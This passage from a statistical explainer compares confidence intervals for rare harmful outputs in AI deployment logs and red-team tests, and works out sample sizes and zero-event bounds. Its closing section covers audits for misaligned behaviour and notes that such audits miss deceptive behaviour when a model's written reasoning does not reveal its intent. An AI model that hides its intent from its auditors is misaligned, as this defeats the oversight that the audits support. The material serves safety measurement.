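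Reading more turns can also lower the interval's coverage in a deployment log, where N is larger. With a true rate of 1.5 per 100,000 turns, the expected count passes 2.96 at about 197,300 turns. Coverage is 94% at 197,000 turns and 79% at 198,000.

Because of these jumps, any table of coverage also depends on which expected counts it lists. Wald's coverage looks poor at an expected count of 3 partly because 3 lies just past a drop. Brown and colleagues point out that no method can avoid such jumps entirely, because counts are whole numbers, but some alternatives have smaller jumps than Wald.

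Many textbooks allow the Wald interval when the expected count is at least 5 or 10. Proposition 1 in the paper by Brown and colleagues shows that such a rule doesn't guarantee 95% coverage, however large N is. Let γ be the smallest expected count that the rule allows. At the rate γ/N, the expected count is γ for every N. As N grows, the distribution of the count at that rate approaches a Poisson distribution with mean γ, so it stays skewed and discrete. In the limit, the worst-case coverage among the rates that the rule allows can therefore be no better than the coverage for a Poisson count with mean γ.

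To find that coverage, note that the Wald interval contains γ when |k − γ| ≤ z√k. Squaring this and solving for k gives the two boundaries

(z² + 2γ ± z√(z² + 4γ)) / 2

For γ = 5, the two cutoffs are 2.14 and 11.71, so the Wald interval contains the true rate when the sample has 3 to 11 events, which happens with probability 0.870. The paper's table gives 0.875 for this case, but its formula and a later passage both give 0.870. The corresponding probabilities are 0.913 for γ = 7 and 0.926 for γ = 10. Each is an upper bound on the worst-case coverage for expected counts of γ or more. For expected counts of 10 or more, the worst case in the limit is 0.905, because coverage drops again when the expected count passes 10.80, the Wald upper limit for 6 events.

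The central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation, implies that Wald coverage approaches 95% as N grows if the rate is fixed. But the N required depends on the rate, and no N is large enough for every rate. If a new filter cuts the rate of harmful turns to a tenth and the auditor reads ten times as many turns in response, the expected count of harmful turns is unchanged and the normal approximation is no better than before.

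Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, simulated samples of 5 million to 100 million trials, a scale closer to that of deployment logs, with a true probability of one in a million. One motivation was safety testing of autonomous vehicles, where failures are rare and the simulator is too complicated for more efficient sampling schemes. At 5 million trials, where the expected count is 5, the Wald interval contained the true probability 87.0% of the time, the Wilson interval 96.3% and the exact interval 98.0%. At 10 million trials, Wald coverage rose to 92.6%. These results agree closely with the calculated values in the table above, although the samples are far larger than those in most audits.

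They also explain the problem with the Berry-Esseen theorem, which bounds the error of a normal approximation. For a one-sided limit with the variance treated as known, the error in coverage is at most about 0.475/√(Np(1 − p)). When harm is rare, Np(1 − p) is nearly equal to the expected count, Np. The bound is 27 percentage points for an expected count of 3 and still almost 5 points for 100. Getting it below one point would take more than 2,000 expected events. Actual errors are much smaller than this worst-case bound, but the bound depends on N only through the expected count.

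The observed count gives an auditor some evidence about whether the condition holds. Bai and Lam object that this check is circular, because concluding from 30 events that the expected count is about 30 already relies on the kind of approximation the check was meant to justify. Even so, 30 events are strong evidence that the expected count is not 3. Observing 5 events is much weaker evidence, because about 18% of samples contain 5 or more events when the expected count is 3.

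### Thresholds from language-model benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for language-model benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) with fewer than a few hundred questions. For a simple share of correct answers, the CLT-based interval is the Wald interval. The researchers drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 benchmarks for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well even at small sizes. Bowyer and colleagues consider the Wald interval appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

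For logs, the threshold has to be stated in events rather than datapoints, so having 200,000 turns does not by itself justify using the Wald interval. A threshold in datapoints works for benchmarks only because neither right nor wrong answers are usually rare. In the simulation, the accuracy is as likely to be near 50% as near 0% or 100%. Averaged over those accuracies, a benchmark of 100 questions has an expected 25 answers of the rarer kind, whether right or wrong, and only a tenth of the accuracies give an expected count below 5. An auditor looking for harm at a rate of 1.5 per 100,000 turns would have to read about 1.7 million turns to expect 25 harmful ones. A benchmark with 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy has 200 expected wrong answers, and the auditor would have to read about 13 million turns to expect as many harmful ones.

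Bowyer and colleagues say they worded their title to avoid implying that the CLT is always reliable above a fixed number of datapoints. The same caution applies to safety benchmarks. If a model fails 3 of 1,000 harmful prompts, the interval is based on 3 events, even though 1,000 is well above their threshold of "a few hundred".

Their Bayesian recommendation also needs care when events are rare. Their uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), in effect adds one event to the count. For 3 events in a huge sample, the limits are 1.09 and 8.77 events. The upper limit matches the exact one, but the lower limit is well above the exact 0.62. When the sample contains no events, the lower limit is 0.025 events, so an auditor who saw no harm in a sample of 200,000 would still rule out every rate below about 0.013 per 100,000. This hardly ever matters when accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

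### Why Clopper-Pearson coverage is too high

The Clopper-Pearson interval limits the error in each tail to 2.5%, but the actual error is usually smaller because counts are whole numbers. When the expected count is 5, the interval misses the true rate if the sample has no events, which happens 0.7% of the time, or at least 11, which happens 1.4% of the time. If it also missed at one event, the lower-tail error would be 4.0%, and if it also missed at 10, the upper-tail error would be 3.2%, both above the limit. The total error is therefore 2.0% instead of 5%, and the coverage is 98.0%.

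When the true expected count is below 3.69 events, the interval can miss it only if the lower limit is too high, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. The upper limit cannot be too low, because it is 3.69 events for a sample with no events and higher for samples with more. Pastor (2005), in *On the coverage probability of the Clopper-Pearson confidence interval*, proves the general result that coverage is at least 97.5% whenever p is below one half and the number of trials N is less than ln(0.025)/ln(1 − p). For small p, this bound on N is approximately 3.69/p. It is 367 trials for a rate of 1% and about 246,000 turns for a rate of 1.5 per 100,000. If an auditor reads 200,000 turns at the latter rate, the nominal 95% interval has 98.8% coverage.

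Pastor reasonably concludes that the interval is unsuitable for applications that need coverage close to the stated level, but the excess coverage shrinks as the number of events grows. Coverage is 95.6% at an expected count of 30, and Bai and Lam found 95.5% at 100.

Bai and Lam's simulations of another sampling scheme show that the excess coverage comes from the discreteness of the count. In this scheme, a study continues until it has found a fixed number of events. The random quantity is then the number of trials, which can take so many values that it is practically continuous. With a target of 5 events, the exact interval designed for this scheme had a coverage of 95.0%, compared with 95.7% for Wald and 92.5% for Wilson.

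The exact interval depends on the rule for when to stop reading. Suppose an auditor decides beforehand to stop at the third harmful turn and reaches it at turn 200,000. The exact upper limit is then 7.22 events, or 3.6 per 100,000 turns, compared with 4.4 per 100,000 for an auditor who planned to read 200,000 turns and found 3 harmful ones. The lower limit is the same for both. An auditor can use the shorter interval only if they adopted the stopping rule before reading. Otherwise, the fixed-sample calculation applies.

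### Where Wilson coverage dips

The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% for most expected counts but has a few narrow dips where the expected count is near zero. The deepest dip comes from samples with one event, which give a lower limit of 0.1765 events. If the true expected count is just below 0.1765, only samples with no events produce an interval that contains it. The probability of such a sample is about e^(−0.1765), so coverage falls to 83.8%. Agresti and Coull show that this dip persists as N grows. It stays at the same expected count, so it moves towards a rate of zero.

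Coverage has smaller dips just below the lower limits for 2 and 3 events, falling to 89.5% just below an expected count of 0.55 and to 91.6% just below 1.02. At higher expected counts, it never falls below 91.6%. For an auditor with 200,000 turns, Wilson coverage is below 90% only for true rates between about 0.05 and 0.09 per 100,000 and in a narrow range around 0.27 per 100,000. At these rates, most samples would contain no harmful turns.

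Brown and colleagues propose removing the dips by lowering the Wilson lower limits for the smallest counts. For 1, 2 and 3 events, they replace the Wilson limits of 0.18, 0.55 and 1.02 events with one-sided 95% Poisson limits of 0.051, 0.355 and 0.818. Giving the whole 5% error to the lower side is safe here because the Wilson upper limit is at least 3.84 events, which is always above the small expected counts that this change affects.

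The Jeffreys interval's coverage also dips. Its upper limit for a sample with no events is an expected count of only 2.51. When the true expected count is just above that, the intervals from the 8% of samples with no events miss it, and coverage falls to about 90%. Brown and colleagues fix this by using the exact upper limit of 3.69 when the count is zero, but they concede that such corrections are somewhat ad hoc, especially for Jeffreys.

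### Misses below and above the true rate

When coverage is 92%, the other 8% of intervals miss the true rate. Some may lie entirely below it, which makes the system look safer than it is, and others entirely above it, which makes the system look more dangerous. Coverage doesn't distinguish these errors, so the table reports them separately, with the percentage of samples whose interval lies below the true rate first.

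| Expected count | Wald: below / above | Wilson: below / above | Jeffreys: below / above | Clopper-Pearson: below / above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8 / 0.1 | 0 / 8.0 | 0 / 1.9 | 0 / 1.9 |
| 3 | 19.9 / 0.4 | 0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 0 / 1.2 |
| 5 | 12.5 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 3.2 | 4.0 / 3.2 | 0.7 / 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.7 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 2.7 | 2.9 / 2.7 | 1.0 / 1.4 |
| 30 | 5.4 / 1.5 | 2.2 / 3.2 | 2.2 / 2.2 | 2.2 / 2.2 |

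When a Wald interval misses the true rate, it usually falls below it, because a low count also makes the standard error too small. Suppose the true rate is 1.5 per 100,000 turns and a developer reads 200,000 turns. In 20% of such samples, the count is 0 or 1 and the Wald interval ends below the true rate. Even at an expected count of 30, where total coverage of 93.1% looks acceptable, the interval lies below the true rate 5.4% of the time, more than twice the 2.5% a reader would assume.

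The Wilson interval errs in the other direction. At counts up to 25, its upper limit is slightly higher than the exact one, so it is at least as safe as Clopper-Pearson for a claim that the rate is no higher than some level. But its lower limit can be too high, which matters to an auditor trying to show that a company has broken a promise. Suppose a company has promised to stay at or below 0.5 harmful turns per 100,000, and its true rate is exactly 0.5. In a sample of 200,000 turns, 3 or more events put the whole Wilson interval above the promised ceiling, because the lower limit for 3 events is 0.51 per 100,000. The auditor would therefore wrongly accuse the company in 8% of samples. With the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose lower limit for 3 events is 0.31, a false accusation requires at least 4 events and happens in 1.9% of samples.

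Jeffreys and mid-P intervals divide their errors more evenly between the two sides. Brown and colleagues find that Jeffreys is balanced in large samples, once they average out the jumps due to discreteness, and they believe the same of mid-P. Wald and Wilson are not balanced in this way, and their two-sided coverage benefits from errors on one side offsetting errors on the other. Brown and colleagues suggest that balance may matter if readers will use the limits one at a time, as readers of safety reports often do because they look mainly at the upper limit. At very small expected counts, though, the Jeffreys upper limit can still be too low more often than its nominal rate. With an expected count of 3, it falls below the true rate in 5.0% of samples, twice the nominal 2.5%.

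### Guaranteed coverage or coverage near 95% on average

Statisticians disagree about what 95% coverage should mean. Under the traditional definition, an interval's coverage must be at least 95% whatever the true rate. Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use intervals think instead of how often a method is right on average across many different problems. By that standard, the exact interval is inaccurate. Averaged over all rates from 0 to 1, coverage in samples of 30 was 97.3% for the exact interval, 95.2% for Wilson and 87.5% for Wald. In samples of 100, Wilson coverage was closer to 95% than exact coverage for 96% of possible rates. Agresti and Coull prefer shorter intervals with coverage usually close to 95% to longer ones with coverage that never falls below it.

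Average coverage over all rates from 0 to 1 is a poor guide for deployment logs, where nearly every rate of interest is close to zero. In samples of 100, Wilson coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of possible rates, but those rates lie next to 0 and 1. The argument for judging intervals by average coverage still holds if we average over expected counts instead. For expected counts spread evenly between 0 and 10, average coverage is about 84% for Wald, 95.4% for Wilson and 97.5% for the exact interval. An auditor who reports many categories of harm with different rates, such as the twenty in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT traffic, could therefore expect about 95% of the Wilson intervals to contain the true rate, if the expected counts are spread across this range and the binomial model holds.

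Average coverage is less relevant to an auditor who tracks one category in one product. If the rate and the sample size are about the same every month, so are the expected count and the coverage. At an expected count of 1, the Wilson interval has 92% coverage every month. The auditor can't check whether coverage is this low, because the expected count is unknown.

In comments published alongside the paper by Brown and colleagues, several statisticians defended the guarantee that coverage never falls below the stated level. George Casella objected to giving students an interval without it. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that if coverage can't be exactly 95%, it's better for it to be too high than too low, and asked how serious a drawback the excess is. They examined two other exact intervals, the Blyth–Still–Casella interval and one based on the likelihood ratio, whose coverage never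 falls below 95% but stays closer to it than Clopper-Pearson's. In samples of 25, both were on average shorter than the Wilson interval for rates below 10%, so guaranteeing coverage at low rates doesn't necessarily require a longer interval.

Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a guarantee derived from one is also approximate. They also noted that the exact intervals in that comparison could be 8% to 10% longer than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals. Their first point matters especially for logs, where clustered turns or an imperfect grader can reduce coverage by far more than the few percentage points that separate Wilson from Clopper-Pearson.

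Still, uncertainty about the model is a weak reason to give up the coverage guarantee in a safety claim. Clustering usually makes real coverage lower than calculated coverage, and a method with 92% calculated coverage leaves less margin for this than one with 98%. An interval that is too narrow is also a more serious error than one that is a little too wide, because users may face a harm rate that the developer has reported as ruled out. With a slightly wide interval, the developer may have to read more turns before claiming that a limit has been met.

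Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2003) faced the same choice in engineering, when they studied control systems whose requirements rarely fail. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* rejects the normal approximation because its coverage can be well below the stated level even in very large samples. They considered Clopper-Pearson limits too slow to compute repeatedly, so they derived a simple formula with guaranteed coverage. For 3 events in a huge sample, it gives 0.15 to 10.77 events, noticeably wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.62 to 8.77. Another guaranteed formula, which Bai and Lam derived from an inequality due to Chernoff, gives −0.2 to 12.7. Standard software now computes the Clopper-Pearson limits almost instantly, so an auditor need not accept this extra width. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when the nominal level has to be guaranteed, and Wilson otherwise.

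Whether a claim depends on the upper or lower limit matters at least as much as this general choice. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson have almost the same upper limit, so choosing between them has little practical effect on a claim that the rate is below some level. But the chance of falsely claiming that the rate is above some level can be 8% with Wilson and 2% with Clopper-Pearson, which makes the Clopper-Pearson guarantee worth having for such claims.

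## How wide the intervals are, how many items to read, and what zero events show

For 3 harmful turns in 200,000, the exact upper limit is 14 times the lower limit, and no other reliable formula narrows that range by much. The auditor can narrow it much further only by reading more turns and finding more harmful ones. The number of turns to read depends on the desired precision and a guess at the rate.

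### From a relative margin to a sample size

The Wald interval is unreliable for small counts, but it gives a simple planning rule. With an expected count of Np, half its width is about 1.96√(Np) events. Dividing by Np gives the relative margin m:

m = 1.96/√(Np), so Np = (1.96/m)² and N = (1.96/m)²/p

McGrath and Burke use the same formula with an extra factor of 1 − p, which is practically 1 for rare events. The margin alone determines how many events are needed, and dividing that number by the guessed rate gives the number of items to read. A margin of 0.4 requires 24 events, which means reading 240,000 items if 1 in 10,000 is harmful and 24 million if 1 in 1,000,000 is. Halving the margin to 0.2 quadruples these numbers to 96 events and 960,000 or 96 million items.

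At a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, most audits are too small to achieve even a margin of 0.4. The 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT traffic would contain 1.3 events on average, and 27% of samples of that size would contain none.

McGrath and Burke recommend margins between 0.1 and 0.5. They consider an interval with a margin above 0.5 too wide to be useful, and a margin below 0.1 requires an impractically large sample. In one of their examples, a COVID-19 vaccine trial, 8 of 21,720 vaccinated people caught the disease, which gives a margin of about 0.69, too wide by their standard. In another, commercial jets had 23 accidents in 21.6 million departures in 2021, which gives a margin of about 0.4. An analyst who wanted a better estimate of the accident rate would have to wait for more departures. Similarly, once auditors have read the whole log of a small AI product, its owner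 would have to wait for more outputs to get a better estimate.

Survey planners often fix an absolute margin instead, such as 4 percentage points, and assume a rate of one half because that requires the largest sample, about 600 items. McGrath and Burke calculate that if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a Wald interval from 600 items contains it only 5.8% of the time, because 94% of such samples contain no events.

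### When the guessed rate is wrong

N is inversely proportional to the guessed rate, so a guess that is too high makes the sample too small. Suppose the auditor plans for 24 events at a rate of 1.5 per 100,000, and so reads 1.6 million turns. If the true rate is 0.5 per 100,000, the expected count is 8 and the margin is about 0.69 instead of 0.4.

Thulin warns that a sample can be too small if it is planned around a wrong guess at the true rate. For an interval of fixed absolute width, this happens when the true rate is closer to one half than the guess, which for rare events means higher than the guess. For a fixed relative margin, it happens when the true rate is lower than the guess, so an auditor who wants a relative margin should err towards a low guess.

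A small pilot sample is a weak basis for guessing the true rate. After 3 events in 200,000 turns, the auditor would need about 550,000 turns to expect 24 events if the true rate were at the upper limit of the exact interval, and about 7.8 million if it were at the lower limit.

Even if the auditor guesses the rate correctly, the number of harmful items found varies by chance. If the expected count is 24, only about half of all samples contain 24 or more harmful items, and the rest give a wider Wald margin than planned. A 90% chance of finding at least 24 requires an expected count of 30.5, which at a rate of 1 in 10,000 means reading 305,000 items instead of 240,000. Alternatively, the auditor can commit beforehand to reading until the 24th harmful item and use an interval designed for that stopping rule.

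### Where the 40% premium for the exact interval comes from

For a margin of 0.4 and a rate of 1 in 10,000, McGrath and Burke list sample sizes of 240,000 for Wald, 250,000 for Wilson, 260,000 for Agresti-Coull and 340,000 for Clopper-Pearson. They attribute the extra 40% that Clopper-Pearson needs over Wald to its conservatism. But the formulas in their appendix use different standards for different intervals, which suggests another explanation.

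For Wilson, the appendix requires half the interval's width to be at most 40% of the rate. For Clopper-Pearson, it requires each limit to be within 40% of the estimate. This interval extends further above the estimate than below it, so the upper limit determines the sample size. With 27 events, for example, the limits are 17.8 and 39.3 events. Half the width is 10.7 events, which is 40% of 27, but the upper limit is 12.3 events, or 45%, above the estimate. The upper limit is not within 40% of the estimate until there are 34 events, which corresponds to the 340,000 items in the table.

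The Wilson interval would also need 34 events under this rule, because both upper limits are then 47.5. The Wilson formula also shows why the premium is 40%. Its upper limit is the expected count λ for which λ − k = 1.96√λ. Setting λ to (1 + m)k, the highest value the margin allows, gives

mk = 1.96 · √((1 + m)k), so k = (1 + m) · (1.96/m)²

The required count is therefore (1 + m) times the count from the Wald planning rule, which is 40% more for a margin of 0.4 and 20% more for a margin of 0.2. The increase comes from controlling the upper limit instead of the average of the two distances, and the choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson has almost no effect on it.

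If the margin is measured as half the interval's total width, the exact interval needs about 27 events to reach a relative margin of 0.40, about 12% more than the 24 that Wald needs. McGrath and Burke's later tables, which do use half the width for every method, agree with this. At a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 and 25 million items, those tables give the exact interval an average relative margin of 0.41, although McGrath and Burke's first table implies that it needs 34 million items to reach 0.40.

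Thulin advises against treating half the interval's width as an error tolerance for a proportion, because doing so suggests that the interval is symmetric around the estimate. This advice applies strongly to rare harms. A developer who wants to write that the true rate is at most 40% above the estimate needs to plan for 34 events. Half the width is adequate if the purpose is only to compare the precision of two audits.

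### What Thulin's formulas cost an auditor

Thulin derived the average width of the Clopper-Pearson interval for large samples:

average width ≈ 2 · 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/N) + 1/N

Thulin shows that the exact interval is wider than the Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Jeffreys intervals by about 1/N, and that to this order of approximation the difference does not depend on the rate or the confidence level. In counts rather than rates, the difference is about one event. For Jeffreys the approximation is already close at a count of 3, where the exact interval is 8.15 events wide and the Jeffreys interval is 7.17. For Wilson the difference is only 0.35 events at a count of 3 and grows to 0.9 at a count of 100.

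For a one-sided upper limit, where the whole 5% error goes to one side, Thulin finds that the exact limit is on average half an event higher than the Jeffreys limit. At a count of 30, for example, the exact limit is 40.7 events and the Jeffreys limit is 40.1.

The exact interval is wider than the Jeffreys interval, so it needs a larger sample to reach the same width. For a total width of 5 percentage points, Thulin finds that it needs 40 more items at any rate between 5% and 95%. When the width d is small compared with the rate, Thulin's formula for the number of extra items reduces to 2/d, which gives the 40. For rare events with rate p, a relative margin m corresponds to a width of 2mp, so the exact interval needs about 1/(mp) extra items, or 1/m extra expected events. That is 2.5 events at a margin of 0.4 and 10 events at a margin of 0.1, where 10 is less than 3% of the 384 events the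 auditor already needs.

The table gives the expected counts for several margins. The column for the exact interval's half-width uses Thulin's average width, and in the last column the upper limit must be within the margin.

| Relative margin | Wald, half-width | Exact, half-width | Exact or Wilson, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 384.1 | 394.1 | 422.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.0 | 101.0 | 115.2 |
| 0.3 | 42.7 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
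| 0.4 | 24.0 | 26.5 | 33.6 |
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 17.3 | 23.0 |

Each entry divided by the guessed rate gives the number of items to read. At a rate of 1.5 per 100,000, the exact interval reaches a margin of 0.5 after about 1.15 million turns, about 13% more than the 1.02 million needed for the Wald interval. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals, and an auditor who can read enough turns for Wald can usually read the extra turns needed to meet that requirement.

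### Are the four intervals similar at a margin of 0.5?

McGrath and Burke argue that the choice among Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson matters much less than statisticians suggest. The Wald interval has its worst coverage at small counts, where every interval is too wide to be useful. Requiring a relative margin of at most 0.5, which takes about 16 events, excludes those cases, and the four intervals then perform similarly.

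The tables support this for width. At a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 and 15 million items, the average relative margin is 0.50 for Wald, 0.52 for Wilson, 0.53 for Agresti-Coull and 0.54 for Clopper-Pearson.

Coverage differs more. McGrath and Burke tabulate it at 21 sample sizes from 15 million to 25 million, where the expected count ranges from 15 to 25.

| Method | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage | Sample sizes with coverage from 94% to 96% |
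|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 91.9% | 94.9% | 12 of 21 |
| Wilson | 93.8% | 96.2% | 17 of 21 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 95.1% | 97.2% | 10 of 21 |

At all of these sample sizes, Wald coverage is below 95% and exact (Clopper-Pearson) coverage is above it. Wald looks slightly better by the 94% to 96% criterion, because that criterion treats 97% coverage as a failure. For a developer making a safety claim, coverage that is too high is a much smaller problem than coverage that is too low.

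Most Wald intervals that miss the true rate still fall below it. At an expected count of 15, the Wald interval falls entirely below the true rate in 7.0% of samples, compared with 1.8% for both the Wilson and exact intervals.

McGrath and Burke also report the smallest sample size at and above which each method keeps its coverage between 94% and 96% and its margin at or below 0.5. Their results correspond to 29 expected events for Wilson, 47 for Agresti-Coull, 74 for Wald and 100 for Clopper-Pearson. If coverage may range from 93% to 97% and the margin may be up to 0.75, the requirements fall to 7.5 events for Wilson, 12 for Agresti-Coull, 28 for Wald and 17 for Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson then needs fewer events than Wald because most of its excess coverage falls within the wider range.

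The thesis holds for width but only loosely for coverage, and even with a margin of 0.5, the Wald interval is not safe to use for an upper limit. McGrath and Burke conclude that Wilson and Agresti-Coull are generally better than the other two. A margin of 0.5 is a reasonable minimum for an audit meant to estimate a rate, as long as the auditor computes a Wilson or exact interval.

### The upper limit when no item is harmful

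A relative margin has no meaning when the count is zero, because the estimated rate is zero. The auditor can still give an upper limit. If the true rate is p, all N items are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N, which is approximately e^(−Np). A one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

e^(−Np) = 0.05, so Np = −ln 0.05 = 3.00 and p = 3.00/N

If none of the N turns read is harmful, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. This limit is the rate at which the Poisson probability of seeing zero events is 5%. Using 2.5% instead gives the upper limit of the exact two-sided 95% interval, 3.69/N. The exact binomial versions, 1 − 0.05^(1/N) and 1 − 0.025^(1/N), give nearly the same limits when N is large. If an auditor reads 200,000 turns and finds nothing harmful, the one-sided and two-sided limits are 1.50 and 1.84 per 100,000.

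The right limit for a count of zero depends on what the auditor planned to report. The one-sided limit is valid if the auditor would have given only an upper limit whatever the count. If the auditor instead uses two-sided exact intervals for positive counts and switches to the one-sided rule of three after finding nothing, coverage can fall below the guaranteed 95%. For example, when the expected count is 3, the reported interval misses the true rate if the count is 0 (5.0% of samples) or at least 8 (1.2%), so coverage is 93.8%.

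*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to red-team tests, in which evaluators send a model prompts designed to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, the upper limit is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. If it passes all 2,100 prompts in the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed, the limit is 0.14%.

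Small tests often find no harmful outputs even when the model is not safe enough. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass all 2,100 prompts 81% of the time, and all 10,000 prompts 37% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, the evaluator needs 29,956 prompts, which is again about 3.00 divided by the rate. For a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the evaluator needs 299,572 prompts.

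A clean sample is weaker evidence that a rate has fallen. Suppose a developer claims to have halved the rate from 1.5 to 0.75 per 100,000 turns, and the auditor finds no harmful outputs in 200,000 turns. The chance of this result is 22% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one. The result is 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so the auditor should multiply the odds in the claim's favour by that factor. Kaur's formula implies that multiplying the odds by 10 would take about 307,000 clean turns, and by 100 about 614,000.

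With 200,000 turns, even a single harmful turn would favour the developer's claim by a factor of 2.2, because the higher rate predicts 3 harmful turns. Kaur shows that which rate a single event supports depends on the sample size. In a much smaller sample, where any harmful turn would be surprising under either rate, one harmful turn is evidence for the higher rate.

All of these calculations bound the rate on the inputs the evaluator sampled. Kaur points out that a test with no harmful outputs puts no upper limit on the rate in deployment unless something links the test inputs to the deployment inputs. A model could fail mostly on requests that are common among users but almost absent from the test. When Kaur compared the wording of two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur notes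 that ordinary queries are only part of deployment and the test prompts may be closer to real attacks.

A random sample of a log avoids this problem for the traffic it was drawn from. The 1.50 per 100,000 applies to that month's eligible turns without any assumption about how typical the prompts are. For traffic the auditor excluded, such as conversations with attached files, the auditor has the same problem as Kaur's evaluator.

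### Detecting a rare category in 100,000 conversations

The rule of three also gives the rate at which a failure is likely to appear at least once in a sample. Sheahan and Carroll used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. They had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each conversation, then graded the new replies in 19 categories of misbehaviour. They calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003%, or 3 expected events in the sample, has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

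They also write that the sample allowed them to estimate rates as low as 0.001%, or one event in 100,000. That is the smallest nonzero rate the sample can show, but the estimate is very imprecise. If the true rate is 0.001%, 37% of samples contain no event. If the sample contains exactly one, the exact interval runs from 0.00003% to 0.0056%, so its upper limit is about 220 times its lower limit.

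The 95% chance applies to one category at a time. If all 19 categories had a true rate of 0.003% and occurred independently, the sample would have a 62% chance of missing at least one. An auditor who wants to rule out a whole list of failures therefore needs more than 3 expected events for each.

### The lower limit when nothing has gone wrong

If the auditor finds no events, the exact lower limit is 0 however many items they read. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, consider this a major shortcoming of Clopper-Pearson. A carefully trained model may still have a small chance of giving a harmful reply, and a lower limit of 0 cannot show that this chance is above zero.

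They propose calculating a lower limit from the model's own probabilities instead. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Their algorithm searches for harmful replies and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. If the grader is right about which replies are harmful, the sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, because any harmful replies the search missed would only add to it. This lower limit therefore holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence.

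In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, for the ingredients of an explosive. At one setting, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful reply ran from 0 to 5.2%. With the same computing budget, the search found a lower limit of about 4 in 10 million for that probability.

However, the budget was only 1,000 tokens. Judging by the upper limits Nazeri and colleagues report, the Clopper-Pearson intervals were based on between 11 and about 95 replies per setting. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 1% of the time, 38% of samples of 95 replies will contain none. Their experiments therefore compare the search with very small samples, though a larger sample with no harmful replies would also have given a lower limit of 0.

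The more important difference for an auditor is that their limit applies to one fixed prompt. If 1 turn in a million contained the explosives prompt, the limit would show only that the harmful share of all traffic was above about 4 in 10 trillion. Nazeri and colleagues leave extending the limit to a distribution of prompts for future work.

When a sample from a log contains no harmful outputs, the lower limit should be 0, because the sample is consistent with a rate of zero. One correctly labelled harmful output proves that the rate is positive, and the exact lower limit then rises to 0.025 events.

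### A threshold for failures nobody has listed

Auditors also want to know whether the log contains kinds of failure they did not think to look for. Williams and colleagues tested for these in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic. They preregistered (publicly recorded before examining the results) the hypothesis that no type of misaligned behaviour outside their twenty categories occurs at a detectable rate.

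To calculate the detectable rate, they assumed that their audit would find any new type with at least 10 occurrences in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new types. They allowed a total error of 5% and divided it equally, which gives each type a 0.5% chance of falling short of 10 occurrences. The chance of missing at least one type can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% even if some types tend to occur together.

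The threshold is then the rate at which a sample has a 0.5% chance of containing 9 or fewer occurrences:

P(K ≤ 9) = 0.05/10 = 0.005

For a Poisson count, this requires an expected count of 20.0. Dividing that count by about 700,000 sampled turns gives 2.86 per 100,000, the threshold that Williams and colleagues report.

By coincidence, this is close to the 3 per 100,000 that Sheahan and Carroll could detect with a sample one-seventh as large. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which ones account for the extra turns.

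| Occurrences needed | New types allowed for | Expected count | Threshold per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 100 | 23.7 | 3.39 |

Most of the increase comes from requiring 10 occurrences. Raising the limit of 10 types to 100 increases the threshold by less than a fifth, so the choice of limit matters less, though it looks arbitrary because nobody can count undiscovered failures.

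The assumption about the audit matters much more. Williams and colleagues assume perfect recall, meaning that the audit never overlooks a type with 10 or more occurrences. Suppose instead that it notices each occurrence with some fixed probability, independently of the others, and that noticing one is enough to start an investigation. At the threshold, the sample contains 20 occurrences on average. The audit then needs to notice only about 27% of them, an average of 5.3, to keep the chance of missing the type at 0.5%. The requirement of 10 occurrences therefore gives some protection against an audit that overlooks occurrences at random.

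A larger sample doesn't help if the audit misses every occurrence for the same reason. An auditing model may not classify a behaviour as misaligned, or the evidence may be absent from what it reads. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on the audited model's written reasoning revealing its intent. If the reasoning doesn't reveal it, the audit will miss 200 occurrences just as it would miss 20.

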